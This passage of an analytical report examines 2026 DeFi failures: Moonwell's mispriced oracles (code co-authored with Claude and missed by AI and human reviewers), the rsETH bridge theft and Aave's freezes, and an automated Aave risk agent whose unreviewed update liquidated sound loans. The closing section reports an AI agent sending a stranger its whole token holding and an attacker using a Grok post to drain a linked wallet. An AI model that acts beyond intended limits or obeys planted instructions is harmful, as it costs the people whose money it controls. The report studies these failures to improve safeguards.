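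The borrower needed almost no money. The security firm CertiK, quoted in Yellow's *$1M Moonwell exploit exposes critical oracle vulnerabilities in DeFi protocols*, found that the borrower repeatedly deposited about 0.02 of the token, obtained with a flash loan, and borrowed more than 20 wstETH, another token for staked ETH. The deposit was worth about $75, but at the faulty price it counted as $116 million, easily enough to support a loan worth more than $70,000. The borrower could then abandon the deposit and keep the loan.

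According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*, the borrower made about 295 ETH, or $1 million, and left Moonwell with almost $3.7 million of bad debt. No committee could have met in 30 seconds. A DeFi commentator cited in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* believes the same person had exploited a price discrepancy on Moonwell during the October 10 crash, which cost the protocol $1.7 million, and was constantly scanning the protocol for more discrepancies.

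### The missing multiplication

The February error was in the opposite direction and priced an asset too low. Coinbase, an exchange, issues cbETH as a receipt for staked ETH, and one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ETH. An oracle must multiply that ratio by the dollar price of ETH, then about $1,960, to get the dollar price of cbETH. An upgrade approved by Moonwell's token holders took effect at 18:01 UTC on February 15, and the new oracle skipped the multiplication and reported the ratio of 1.12 as a price of $1.12.

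A liquidation contract uses the oracle price to work out how much collateral a bot receives:

tokens seized = debt repaid × (1 + bonus) ÷ oracle price

With a 5% bonus and the correct price, a bot would have had to repay about $2,095 to receive one cbETH, but at a price of $1.12 it had to repay only $1.07. The table shows the effect on a borrower with 10 cbETH, a debt of $12,000 and a liquidation threshold of 80%.

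| | Correct price | Faulty price |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one cbETH | $2,200 | $1.12 |
| Collateral value | $22,000 | $11.20 |
| Health factor | 1.47 | 0.0007 |
| Repayment needed to seize all 10 cbETH | no liquidation allowed | $10.67 |
| Debt left after the seizure | – | $11,989 |

The loan was sound, but a bot could take $22,000 of collateral for less than $11. A rule limiting each liquidation to half the debt would not have prevented this, because the bot needed to repay less than a thousandth of the debt. The borrower would keep the $12,000 loan and have no reason to repay it, leaving Moonwell with bad debt.

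Rekt's *Moonwell* reports that bots seized 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million, and that bad debt came to $1.78 million across eleven assets. It also describes a second group of users who exploited the same price by borrowing cbETH. At an 80% threshold, $100 of sound collateral would have supported a loan of about 71 cbETH, worth $157,000. This group traded less but may have done more damage to the protocol. About $1.03 million of the bad debt, or 58%, was owed in cbETH, and borrowers who had posted cbETH as collateral would have had little reason to borrow it.

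### Why the caps did not stop the liquidations

Anthias Labs, Moonwell's risk manager, noticed the wrong price within four minutes and cut the borrowing cap for cbETH to 0.01. This ended the borrowing of underpriced cbETH but did not protect existing borrowers from liquidation, because a contract checks the caps only when someone makes a deposit or takes out a loan. A liquidator repays an existing debt and receives collateral already in the protocol, so the caps don't apply.

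Moonwell divided these powers on purpose. When it expanded to Optimism, a proposal published on Goverland let the risk firm Gauntlet adjust caps directly as "Cap Guardian", but changes to how much users could borrow against each asset required governance. So did replacing an oracle. According to Moonwell's post-mortem, quoted by Protos, a correction needed five days for the vote and timelock, which "could not be bypassed". Bots could keep liquidating cbETH loans during that time.

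Moonwell's later recovery proposal covered liquidations up to February 18. MEXC's *Moonwell Proposes $2.68M Recovery Plan After cbETH Liquidation Incident Harms 181 Borrowers* (2026) gives the borrowers' net losses as $2.68 million, with cbETH valued at $2,200. That is at least 1,218 cbETH, so bots probably seized more than 100 cbETH after the first count.

Adding the $2.68 million to the bad debt would count some losses twice. Moonwell calculated each borrower's loss as the collateral seized minus the debt that bots repaid. For the borrower in the table, that gives $21,989, but a borrower who keeps the $12,000 loan has lost only about $10,000. The rest is already included in the protocol's bad debt.

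Moonwell proposed to pay borrowers about $310,000 immediately from a treasury and the remaining $2.37 million from future income. Part of that income would come from the feature that the faulty upgrade had introduced, which captures some of the profit liquidators make when an oracle updates its price.

### What the AI tools wrote and missed

The code change was public, and people soon noticed that it listed Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, as a co-author. A Moonwell contributor had submitted the change with Claude's help. Most of the contributions Rekt lists for Claude were housekeeping and small safeguards, including a test that the reported price was greater than zero, which $1.12 passes. GitHub's AI tool Copilot reviewed all four changed files and left four comments, but it did not catch the missing multiplication. The human reviewers missed it too, and 99.1% of the votes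 cast were in favor of the upgrade.

This is good evidence that two AI tools missed a serious error, but weaker evidence that AI caused it, because a co-author line does not show who chose the price source. Rekt nevertheless concludes that the AI made the mistake. The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) also attributes the faulty code partly to Claude, but that incident-database entry is itself an AI-generated summary, with a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

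The security auditor who first blamed Claude later accepted that even senior developers could have made the same mistake and faulted Moonwell for inadequate testing, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. Mikko Ohtamaa of the firm Trading Strategy said that automated tests should catch such errors whoever writes the code, and that Moonwell had no test for whether a price was plausible. Comparing the new oracle's price with the old one's would have caught the error, since they differed by a factor of about 2,000.

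AI may have contributed less directly, by increasing the amount of code that people had to review. Protos reports that the contributor's GitHub profile showed more than 1,000 commits (saved code changes) in a week. Nobody can review that many changes carefully, although the number does not show how many involved AI or needed close attention.

### Stolen tokens as collateral

By April 2026, rsETH was in use on about 20 blockchains. Kelp locked original tokens in a contract on Ethereum and issued copies on the other chains, so the contract was supposed to hold at least one original for every copy. When someone destroyed a copy, the contract received an instruction through the service LayerZero to release an original.

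A single verifier, run by LayerZero Labs, checked whether messages from the blockchain Unichain were genuine. Attackers took over two of the computers that supplied its data and flooded the backups with traffic so that it would rely on the corrupted ones. At 17:35 UTC on April 18, a forged message released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, although nobody had destroyed the corresponding copies on Unichain. This left 223 rsETH in the contract.

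According to Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)*, the attacker deposited 89,567 of these rsETH tokens on Aave and borrowed 82,650 WETH (ETH in token form) and 821 wstETH. Selling that much rsETH at once would have sharply lowered its price, but Aave lent against it at the oracle price. Aave also allowed loans of up to 93% of the collateral's value because the prices of rsETH and ETH normally move together.

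The attacker's largest position held $131.07 million of rsETH against a debt of $121.29 million. With a liquidation threshold of 95%, its health factor was 131.07 × 0.95 ÷ 121.29, or 1.03. Because this was above 1, no bot was allowed to liquidate the position. The oracle based its price on Kelp's rsETH-to-ETH exchange rate, which had not changed, and could not detect that the tokens backing the copies were gone.

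A lower price would have allowed liquidation but would not have recovered the money. Liquidators can only take and sell what is left in the account, and the attacker had already withdrawn the ETH. In one of Aave's scenarios, all rsETH holders shared the loss and the token fell by 15.12%. The collateral in the largest position would then have been worth $111.3 million, about $10 million less than the debt, even before any liquidation bonus. At the old price, no sensible liquidator would have repaid $121 million for tokens whose backing was in doubt.

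Aave estimated bad debt at $123.7 million in that scenario. If only the copies on other blockchains lost value, bad debt would be $230.1 million, and lenders in Aave's WETH pool on the blockchain Mantle would be short by 71%. The first scenario produces less bad debt because it spreads the loss over many more loans, each with a small buffer of extra collateral.

### Why lenders could not withdraw

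Aave lends out most of what its users deposit and pays withdrawals from the rest. Glassnode's *Anatomy of a Liquidity Freeze* found that Aave's main WETH pool had $689 million available at 17:00 UTC and only $1.5 million two hours later. The attacker's loans from that pool were about $122 million, less than a fifth of the decline. Most of the rest probably went to depositors who heard the news and withdrew their money in time. The crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun alone withdrew about 65,584 ETH, worth roughly $150 million.

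Depositors who were too late to withdraw their WETH could still use it as collateral, so they borrowed about $300 million in dollar tokens as another way out. By the next morning, this had emptied the pools of the two main dollar tokens, USDT and USDC. People who had never used rsETH could no longer withdraw their savings from Aave.

The empty pool also threatened ordinary liquidations. A bot that liquidated a loan backed by WETH would have received a claim on the pool instead of WETH it could sell. Bots that rely on flash loans would have struggled, because they need cash at once. Aave calculated that a 20% fall in ETH would open $53 million of debt on Ethereum to liquidation, and a 50% fall $940 million. ETH did not crash that week, so the system did not face liquidations on that scale.

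### When each freeze came

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the theft |
|---|---|---|
| April 18, 17:35 | The forged message releases 116,500 rsETH | – |
| 18:21 | Kelp pauses its contracts | 46 minutes |
| 18:52 | Aave's guardian starts freezing rsETH | 1 h 17 min |
| 19:00 | Aave's main WETH pool is almost empty | 1 h 25 min |
| April 19, 02:28 | Aave's guardian freezes WETH in six markets | 8 h 53 min |
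| April 21, 03:35 | Arbitrum's council finishes moving 30,766 ETH out of the attacker's reach | 58 hours |

The incident report dates the WETH freeze to April 20. Glassnode's date of April 19 is more likely, because Pablo (2026) posted a reply in *rsETH incident — 2026-04-18* after the announcement, at 11:35 on April 19.

Kelp's pause came too late to save the first 116,500 rsETH, but Glassnode credits it with blocking two more forged messages for about 40,000 rsETH each. Aave's first freeze stopped anyone from borrowing against more rsETH, but only after the attacker had finished borrowing.

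The WETH freeze is harder to defend. Aave wanted to stop people from borrowing against WETH and spreading the problem to other pools, but the USDT pool was already nearly empty. The freeze also blocked new WETH deposits, which Glassnode describes as the main way the WETH pool could have refilled. Aave then cut the interest rate for WETH borrowers. In four smaller markets, for example, the rate for a fully lent-out pool fell from 8.5–10.5% to 3%. The cut kept interest from pushing heavily indebted borrowers into liquidation, but it also gave them less reason to repay and free up WETH for depositors.

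Restoring normal service took about a month. Aave returned its WETH borrowing limits to their earlier levels in May, according to Sandmark's *Aave Restores WETH Collateral Limits as rsETH Recovery Effort Gains Ground* (2026). Meanwhile, a user who had held no rsETH complained on Aave's forum that ETH was stuck on Base while their loans were becoming risky.

The slowest intervention was one of the most valuable. The Security Council of Arbitrum, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum, can change the system in an emergency. According to its announcement on Aave's forum, the council moved 30,766 ETH, worth about $71 million, from the attacker's address to a wallet that only Arbitrum's governance can open. The transfer succeeded after 58 hours because the attacker had left the ETH at that address.

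### Who paid for the missing ETH

Aave, Kelp and other DeFi organizations formed DeFi United to replace the missing backing. TokenLogic set out the sums in *[ARFC] rsETH Incident Funding Update* (2026).

| | ETH |
|---|---|
| Needed to back all rsETH copies on other blockchains | 163,183 |
| Recovered by Kelp | −43,168 |
| Frozen by Arbitrum's council | −30,766 |
| Expected from liquidating the attacker's position on Aave | −12,323 |
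| Expected from liquidating the attacker's position on Compound | −1,845 |
| Remaining gap | 75,081 |

By April 24, several organizations and individuals had promised to donate 14,570 ETH. Mantle offered to lend up to 30,000 ETH, and TokenLogic, which works for Aave, asked token holders to contribute another 25,000 ETH (about $57.5 million) from Aave's treasury.

Some donors were protecting their own customers. According to OAK Research's *DeFi won but at what cost*, the staking service Lido offered up to 2,500 of its staked-ETH tokens because depositors in one of its products could otherwise have lost up to 9,000 ETH. Lido would contribute only if the donations together covered the whole gap, since a partial rescue would still have left those depositors with losses.

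Contributions to the rescue passed $320 million, according to The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions*. MEXC's *Aave’s April 2026 rsETH Incident Post Mortem* (2026) reports that the group refilled Kelp's contract in five stages. Aave's lenders therefore avoided the large permanent losses described in both scenarios, although many could not access their money for weeks. The cost fell mainly on the donors and on whoever repays the loans.

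No rule obliged most of these donors to pay, so Aave's lenders were lucky that wealthy organizations had so much to lose from a failure. MakerDAO's rules in 2020, by contrast, made MKR holders responsible for missing DAI. Aave did have a safety fund called Umbrella, whose members earn rewards for automatically covering bad debt, but its WETH fund held only about $54 million and covered only the main Ethereum market.

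Better limits would have made the outcome depend less on luck. Glassnode notes that SparkLend, another lender, had dropped rsETH as collateral in January and lost nothing. Morpho, which keeps its lending markets separate, lost about $1 million. Commenters on TokenLogic's proposal objected to paying for the rescue without first tightening the rules that had let users borrow 93% of the value of their rsETH collateral. That criticism seems right, although delaying the rescue would have punished lenders for a decision they had not made.

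### Which powers had to wait

Moonwell's risk manager could change caps immediately, Aave's guardian could freeze markets, and Kelp could pause its contracts. These powers mostly stop new activity. Replacing Moonwell's oracle required a vote and a timelock. Aave's token holders also had to vote on liquidating the attacker, because the attacker's health factors were above 1. That proposal was cancelled and recreated, and users complained that governance was slow.

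The power to replace oracles instantly would be extremely dangerous in the wrong hands, even though a five-day wait seems absurdly long when a price is wrong by a factor of 2,000. A thief who stole the key could price cbETH at $1.12 and seize borrowers' collateral, or price a token at $5.8 billion and borrow everything in the protocol. Both Moonwell incidents show how quickly someone could profit from prices this wrong. By comparison, lowering a cap can do little harm beyond turning away new business.

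A delay protects users only if somebody checks the change while it is pending. The faulty Moonwell upgrade had also gone through governance, and presumably through the same five-day process, since it replaced oracles. A program could have simulated the upgrade during that time and compared the resulting prices with the market, but nobody seems to have done this.

Moonwell also needed a way to stop cbETH liquidations quickly without setting a new price, as the strictest setting of MakerDAO's circuit breaker allows. A short halt would have been well worth the risk of leaving some unsafe loans in place, because bad loans usually deteriorate over hours, while the faulty price wiped out healthy borrowers almost immediately.

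Freezes can also change who bears a loss. Aave's incident report recommended pausing Umbrella's WETH fund, most of whose members had already asked to withdraw. A pause of more than 22 days would have made their exit requests expire and kept their money available to cover losses. Members objected that they had signed up for automatic rules with a published exit period. They had a good case, because an emergency power meant to protect users would have stopped some of them from withdrawing.

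Arbitrum's council had a much stronger power: it could move someone's ETH without the owner's key. Using that power against a thief was easy to justify, but a dispute soon followed over who should get the money. A lawyer for people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea served Arbitrum with an order restraining it from releasing the ETH (Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*). The lawyer's firm argued that the ETH was North Korean property because investigators had linked the theft to the country's Lazarus Group. According to The Defiant's *Court greenlights Arbitrum DAO vote to move $71M in recovered Kelp ETH*, a judge let the vote on releasing the money go ahead but did not decide whether the creditors could claim it. The vote had passed by June 1, according to Sandmark's *Aave Plans Sweeping Risk Overhaul After Kelp Hack*. That autumn, the council used its power again to recover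 $30 million linked to a hack of Binance. *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026) describes renewed concern about how much control the council has.

### Automatic freezes

After the rsETH theft, users in Aave's thread *rsETH incident — 2026-04-18* (2026) pointed out that attackers act faster than human guardians can. Some wanted programs that freeze a market when they detect suspicious activity. Others suggested limiting how much anyone can borrow in a given period, which would slow an attacker down without requiring the software to recognize an attack. According to ForkLog, Aave later proposed automatically cutting an asset's borrowing limit when the asset reaches a critical level of risk.

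The right trigger depends on the failure. A contract that rejected any price more than 50% away from the previous one could have caught both Moonwell errors, provided it compared a new oracle's price with the old one's. It would have missed the rsETH theft, because the price of rsETH never moved. The warning sign there was that Kelp's contract on Ethereum lost 99.8% of its rsETH in one block. A program monitoring that balance could have stopped new loans against rsETH within seconds, before the attacker had borrowed much. A false alarm would only have kept honest users from taking out such loans until someone checked, so people could reasonably leave this freeze to software.

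## Aave, March 2026: an automated risk agent's first update

On March 10, 2026, five weeks before the rsETH crisis, an automated risk agent made its first change to Aave's price settings. It lowered the price Aave used for one token by about 2.85%, and bots then liquidated about $26 million of collateral from borrowers whose loans were sound. Nobody had attacked Aave, and the market had not moved. Aave's token holders had voted to let software change these settings without human approval.

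The incident is the closest precedent in DeFi for giving an AI agent authority over other people's money. The published accounts describe an automated rule system that looked up a past exchange rate and sent it to a contract. They do not show a language model making the decision. Chaos Labs, the risk firm that ran the system, kept the code private, so outsiders cannot check the details.

### A cap on the price of staked ETH

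The token was wstETH, which Lido issues for staked ETH. Staking rewards make each wstETH worth slightly more ETH over time, and Lido's contracts report the exchange rate. Aave multiplies that rate by the price of ETH to value wstETH. Anyone who inflated the rate could borrow against value that did not exist, as Eisenberg did on Mango Markets.

Aave guards against this with the Correlated Asset Price Oracle (CAPO), which limits how fast the rate can rise. BGD Labs, the engineering team behind Aave V3, designed CAPO. In *Correlated-asset price oracle*, the team reasoned that wstETH had been gaining 3–5% a year, so Aave could safely ignore a sudden jump. The founder of another staking firm warned in the same discussion that whoever held the private key behind either of two similar tokens could raise its rate at will and steal more than $100 million.

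CAPO has three settings: a past exchange rate (the snapshot ratio), the date of that rate (the snapshot timestamp) and a maximum yearly growth. They determine the highest rate Aave will accept:

cap = snapshot ratio × (1 + maximum yearly growth × days since snapshot ÷ 365)

Aave uses the reported rate or the cap, whichever is lower.

The cap grows faster than the real rate, so an old snapshot gives weak protection. On the Polygon blockchain, Aave's wstETH snapshot was 1.1571, taken in February 2024, and the cap grew from there by 9.68% a year. After 803 days the cap was about 1.40, while the real rate was 1.233. An attacker could therefore have inflated the rate by almost 14% before the cap had any effect.

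### From a vote to an automatic change

BGD Labs advised refreshing snapshots every month or two. At first, only a governance vote could refresh them, because BGD Labs thought giving anyone else the power would require extra checks. Some snapshots then went more than two years without a refresh.

Chaos Labs' *Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles* (2025) proposed leaving the job to software it called "autonomous agents". Token holders approved the idea in July 2025. In November they approved a general system for such updates, set out in Chaos Labs and BGD Labs' *Chaos Risk Agents*. The later *Risk Agents maintenance proposal* activated the CAPO agent for 14 tokens on Ethereum.

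An update goes through four steps:

1. Chaos Labs' software calculates new settings outside the blockchain and publishes them to a contract.
2. A second contract, the Agent Hub, checks general conditions such as the minimum time since the last update.
3. A small contract for that type of update, the risk agent itself, checks that each change is within its limits.
4. The risk agent writes the new settings into Aave, using administrative rights that governance has given it.

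An automation service triggers the last steps, so no person has to approve anything. On March 10, the Agent Hub executed the update one block after it was published, according to Rekt's *AAVE* (2026).

Aave also had a slower, manual channel. Its risk stewards are contracts that let risk firms make limited changes without a vote. A manual change needed signatures from Chaos Labs, which recommended it, and BGD Labs, which signed after checking that it matched what Chaos Labs had announced. The automated channel had no second signer and no timelock.

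Chaos Labs' automated systems had made more than 1,200 updates to over 3,000 settings without an incident, according to Rekt. But those updates concerned other settings, and the CAPO agent had never made an update before.

### How the cap fell below the market rate

The snapshot ratio for wstETH on Ethereum was about 1.1572 and more than a year old. Chaos Labs' software looked up the exchange rate from seven days earlier and set a target of 1.2282, an increase of 6.1%. The risk agent's limit allowed a change of only 3% every three days:

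1.1572 × 1.03 = 1.1919

The timestamp had no such limit and moved all the way to March 3. CAPO therefore calculated as if one wstETH had been worth 1.1919 ETH on that date, when it had been worth 1.2282. Seven days of permitted growth raised the cap only to roughly 1.1939, according to Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026). The market rate was about 1.229, so Aave's price was about 2.85% too low.

With a growth limit of 9.68%, the formula gives 1.1941. The small difference would disappear if the same update had also cut the growth limit by the 10% the agent was allowed, to 8.71%.

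The ratio and the timestamp make sense only as a pair, as the possible combinations show.

| Snapshot ratio | Snapshot timestamp | Cap on March 10 | Compared with the market rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1572 (no update) | More than a year old | At least 1.269 | At least 3% above |
| 1.2282 (the target) | March 3 | 1.2305 | 0.1% above |
| 1.1919 (the actual update) | March 3 | 1.1939 | 2.85% below |
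| 1.1572 (new timestamp only) | March 3 | 1.159 | 5.7% below |
| 1.1919 | November 8, 2025 | 1.2305 | 0.1% above |

Doing nothing would have left the cap too loose but would not have harmed any borrower. The last row shows that the limited ratio could have worked with an older timestamp. Chaos Labs later promised to calculate timestamps this way whenever the ratio cannot reach its target in one step.

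### Which loans fell

When the price of the collateral drops by 2.85%, the health factor drops by the same percentage. A loan therefore became open to liquidation if

health factor × 0.9715 < 1

which means a health factor below about 1.029. Most ordinary loans have more room than that. The exceptions were mainly in E-Mode, which lets people borrow more when collateral and debt move together in price. It suits borrowers who keep borrowing ETH to buy more wstETH, which multiplies their staking rewards. A fall in the price of ETH barely affects such a loan, so a health factor close to 1 can seem safe.

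Suppose a borrower has 100 wstETH, a debt of 114 ETH and a liquidation threshold of 95%.

| | Market rate | Faulty cap |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one wstETH | 1.229 ETH | 1.1939 ETH |
| Collateral value | 122.9 ETH | 119.4 ETH |
| Health factor | 1.024 | 0.995 |

A bot can now repay half the debt, 57 ETH. In return it receives 48.2 wstETH of collateral, which Aave values at 57.57 ETH, the repayment plus a 1% bonus. At the market rate those tokens are worth 59.3 ETH. The bot gains about 2.3 ETH, mostly because Aave's price is wrong, and the borrower loses the same amount. The borrower had only 8.9 ETH of their own money in the position, so a price error of less than 3% has cost them a quarter of it.

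Bots liquidated 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts. Published values for this collateral range from $26 million to $27.8 million, but the borrowers lost only about 512 ETH, or roughly $1 million. Liquidators took 499 ETH of that, and Aave collected 13 ETH in fees.

Chaos Labs stressed that Aave had no bad debt. That was good for lenders, but it is weak evidence that the safeguards worked, since the error only slightly undervalued sound collateral. In the example, a bot could have closed the whole loan at the faulty price and still left the borrower with about 4 ETH.

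### Correction and compensation

LlamaRisk says in its *Post-Mortem* (2026), a reply to Chaos Labs' account, that it noticed the unusual liquidations within minutes and alerted the others. But Aave's price stayed too low for more than four hours, according to LlamaRisk's *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management* (2026).

The first response was to cut the borrowing cap for wstETH to 1 token in the two affected markets. As at Moonwell, this could not stop liquidations. The risk stewards then fixed the error manually by raising the snapshot ratio to match the new timestamp. The automated agent could not have corrected the mistake that day, because its limit also required a three-day wait between changes to the ratio.

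TokenLogic's *wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026) proposed that Aave refund the borrowers in full from its treasury.

| | ETH |
|---|---|
| Borrowers' losses from the low price | 382.76 |
| Borrowers' losses from liquidation bonuses | 129.72 |
| Goodwill allowance | 1.00 |
| Recovered from a block builder | −141.60 |
| Aave's own liquidation fees | −13.32 |
| Returned by a bot operator after negotiation | −41.62 |
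| Net cost to Aave's treasury | 316.94 |

BGD Labs negotiated with the bot operator, who had profited from the liquidations. The recoveries together covered almost 40% of the borrowers' losses, far more than MakerDAO's or Moonwell's borrowers could have expected so soon.

Hardly anyone disputed the refund, but some disputed who should pay for it. One participant in the discussion supported paying borrowers at once and wanted Chaos Labs to reimburse the treasury, if necessary through deductions from its fees. The participant argued that Aave's contractors would otherwise have no financial reason to test their systems properly. This is a good argument, because Chaos Labs could have prevented the error with a simple test, while the borrowers could not have prevented it and the token holders could have done so only indirectly. TokenLogic's plan did not include any payment from Chaos Labs.

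### What caused the error?

Chaos Labs first described the incident as a configuration problem caused by different limits in the smart contracts. It said that its software had targeted the right values and that neither CAPO nor the software had a design flaw.

LlamaRisk disagreed. The 3% limit was a known, fixed part of the contract, and the software was supposed to produce settings that worked within it. The error would have appeared in any test that used the real contracts, because it did not depend on market conditions or on what anyone else did.

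Chaos Labs then accepted responsibility as the operator and blamed an "integration gap" between the software and the contracts. It still called the error a "narrow edge case" that arose only because the snapshot was so old. wstETH's exchange rate normally moves by less than 0.1% in a week, far below the 3% limit.

The defence is weak because old snapshots were the reason for building the agent. They were also common. LlamaRisk (2026) listed outdated snapshots a few weeks later, and by its figures seven other tokens on the agent's list needed increases of 5.4% to 6.7%. If the software had handled their first updates the same way, it would have set their caps too low as well.

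LlamaRisk's account of the software is more convincing, but the contracts were also partly at fault. According to LlamaRisk, they check that a new timestamp is more recent than the old one, falls within a permitted range of ages, and comes with a ratio no higher than the current exchange rate. These checks prevent a cap that is too high or too old. The faulty update passed all of them because none compared the resulting cap with the market rate.

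BGD Labs had already warned in its original design that poor maintenance could push an asset's price too low. When LlamaRisk endorsed automation in July 2025, it noted that a growth limit set too low would undervalue collateral. It mentioned that users could then borrow less, but not that existing borrowers could be liquidated.

### An earlier dispute over interest rates

Two weeks before the CAPO error, LlamaRisk had criticized another of Chaos Labs' automated systems. Aave raises interest rates gently as borrowers draw down a lending pool, then steeply once they have taken more than a set share of it. The steep increase encourages borrowers to repay so that depositors can withdraw. A setting called slope2 controls how steep that increase is.

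For WETH, slope2 used to be fixed at 20%. Chaos Labs' system replaced this with a value that started at 8% and was supposed to rise the longer the pool stayed too empty. LlamaRisk's *Retro* (2026) examined the system's first real test, in February 2026. On February 6, with about 95% of the WETH lent out, slope2 fell to 6.5%. The first increase came 14 hours later, and the value peaked at 9.75%. It then dropped and spent 125 hours below 8%.

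On February 15, borrowers had taken 99.85% of the pool. The highest rate that Aave could charge was the sum of the gentle part and slope2:

2.45% + 6.73% = 9.18%

With the old fixed setting, it would have been 22.45%.

Chaos Labs replied that it had cut slope2 on purpose, because staking rewards had declined and a sudden jump in interest could have forced heavily indebted borrowers to sell staked ETH all at once. It said that 8% was a starting value and had never been a floor. Depositors had withdrawn more than 600,000 ETH since February 2, while borrowers had reduced their debts by only about 340,000 ETH. The market had adjusted without a rush to sell.

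The economic argument is reasonable, and no bad debt followed. The claim about the floor is harder to accept, because an earlier post quoted by LlamaRisk said slope2 would start at its minimum value. The published description also said the rate would always stay within set limits.

The more serious problem was that nobody outside Chaos Labs could tell a malfunction from a decision. Token holders had approved a formula, but people at Chaos Labs could change the values it used, and only the results appeared on the blockchain. Chaos Labs offered regular reports, but another participant still asked for a full account of the exact settings and the reason for each departure from the published design.

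### LlamaRisk's four demands

After the CAPO error, LlamaRisk made several proposals for automated agents, which came down to four controls.

The operator could simulate each update on a copy of the blockchain and check the result before executing it. This would have caught the March error, because the simulated cap would have been below the market rate. The simulation takes few resources, and Chaos Labs promised to add a similar check to its own software.

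Before an agent goes live, an independent reviewer could check what happens if it sends the most extreme update its limits allow. For CAPO, that review could have found the case in the fourth row of the table above, where the timestamp is updated but the ratio does not change. The cap would then have been 5.7% below the market rate, which would have exposed loans with a health factor of up to about 1.06 to liquidation.

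LlamaRisk asked to become one of the signers for the risk stewards. That alone would not have prevented the faulty update, because it came through the automated channel, which needed no signatures.

LlamaRisk could see what arrived on the blockchain but not the private code Chaos Labs had used to calculate it. It offered to review the tests privately so that Chaos Labs would not have to publish its methods. The slope2 dispute is the best argument for such a review.

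LlamaRisk had an interest in these changes because it was Aave's other hired risk firm and wanted a larger role, but the first two proposals are still sensible.

One participant suggested a circuit breaker that would pause liquidations after an abnormal fall in the exchange rate. Chaos Labs objected that CAPO sometimes has to hold the price below the reported rate to block an inflated one. That objection applies to a rule that the cap can never be below the reported rate, but not to checking the cap once, when an update arrives. If the contract wrongly rejected an update, the old settings would remain in place for a while, and they had already been in place for more than a year.

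### After Chaos Labs and BGD Labs left

Both firms behind the agent soon left Aave. BGD Labs had announced in February that it would leave after April 1, according to TMGM's *Aave faces key exits as Chaos Labs flags V4 upgrade risks*. Chaos Labs announced its departure in early April. The Defiant's *Chaos Labs Terminates Aave Engagement Citing Risk Misalignment* reports a dispute over Chaos Labs' budget. Aave's founder, Stani Kulechov, said Chaos Labs had also asked to become the only risk manager and to replace Chainlink's price feeds with its own in new markets. These accounts do not link the departure to the March error.

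Aave Labs and LlamaRisk took over the two signatures for manual changes. LlamaRisk became a co-signer mainly because the previous signers had left, and it had been one for less than two weeks when the rsETH crisis began.

The automated updates stopped on April 8. LlamaRisk took over the work, including the CAPO snapshots, and did it by hand. *Risk Stewards: August 2026* shows that Aave was still changing interest rates through the risk stewards in August.

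Turning off the agents removed the risk of another automatic error but left the old snapshots in place. In late April, the cap for sUSDe, a dollar token that earns interest, was 52% above the token's real exchange rate. If an attacker had pushed the reported rate up to the cap, sUSDe's 94% liquidation threshold would have let each $100 of real collateral support as much as $143 of debt before liquidation. LlamaRisk proposed new snapshots for sUSDe and many other tokens, taking each ratio and timestamp from the same moment so that the two settings matched.

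Another plan, *Manual Risk Agents*, would have added a one-day timelock to manual updates, during which LlamaRisk could cancel them. The plan might later have covered automated agents too, perhaps with different delays. Chaos Labs was to propose the updates, so after it left, somebody would have to revise the plan. A one-day delay would have worked for CAPO, which could easily use snapshots a day older, but it would work less well for interest rates when a pool is running out of money.

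LlamaRisk later proposed a return to automation in *Upgrade PT Risk Oracle to Protocol-Owned Infrastructure on CRE*. The proposal starts with PT tokens, which pay a fixed amount on a set date, much like bonds. Aave's governance would own the contracts, and a public register would show the values behind each calculation. CAPO and slope2 would move to the same system later. LlamaRisk also planned pre-execution checks for CAPO for the following year.

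The proposal addresses the secrecy of the calculation more than the speed of the updates. The software would still publish and execute each update in a single transaction, so nobody could intervene before it took effect. Anyone could check the calculation, but only after it had affected borrowers.

### Limits on settings and limits on prices

The March error came from the 3% safety limit. Without it, the ratio would have reached 1.2282 and the cap would have been correct. Chaos Labs had originally suggested a looser limit of 5% every 14 days, which would have allowed a ratio of 1.2151 and a cap about 1% below the market rate. Only loans with a health factor below about 1.01 would then have been at risk.

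Agents still need limits. If a misplaced decimal point had led the software to calculate a target of 0.12, an agent without limits could have cut the price by 90% and exposed nearly every borrower with wstETH collateral to liquidation. Moonwell's faulty cbETH oracle had no such limit. Aave's agent made a mistake with far more collateral at stake, yet the borrowers' losses were less than half as large as Moonwell's.

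The limit applied to only one of two settings that had to change together. Each value looked acceptable alone, and the contract did not check their combined effect. A limit on the resulting price would have avoided this problem. If no update could lower Aave's price for wstETH by more than 0.1%, for instance, the March update would have endangered only loans with a health factor below about 1.001, whatever settings the software had sent.

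LlamaRisk's design for PT tokens includes a limit of this kind. Each update can lower the price by at most a set amount, 0.1% in LlamaRisk's historical tests, and there must be a wait before the next reduction. Increases have no such limit, because they cannot push a borrower into liquidation. But if an asset really does lose value, Aave would keep lending against too high a price until the permitted reductions caught up, and the lenders would bear that risk. LlamaRisk acknowledges that a smaller limit lets the overpricing build up over more days.

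## Lobstar Wilde, Grok and DeFi investment agents: AI systems with real money

Aave's risk agent followed a fixed procedure, although its developers called it autonomous. By early 2026, people were also giving control of money to language models that chose their own actions. In February one such agent, Lobstar Wilde, sent a stranger its entire holding of a token, worth several hundred thousand dollars on paper, instead of the intended $300 or so. In May an attacker used a public post by Grok, xAI's chatbot, to take about $174,000 from a wallet tied to Grok's account. Most of the language models that traded real money in public trials lost money.

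These agents are no longer rare. The brokerage Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading by AI agents by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*

### A small gift of 52 million tokens

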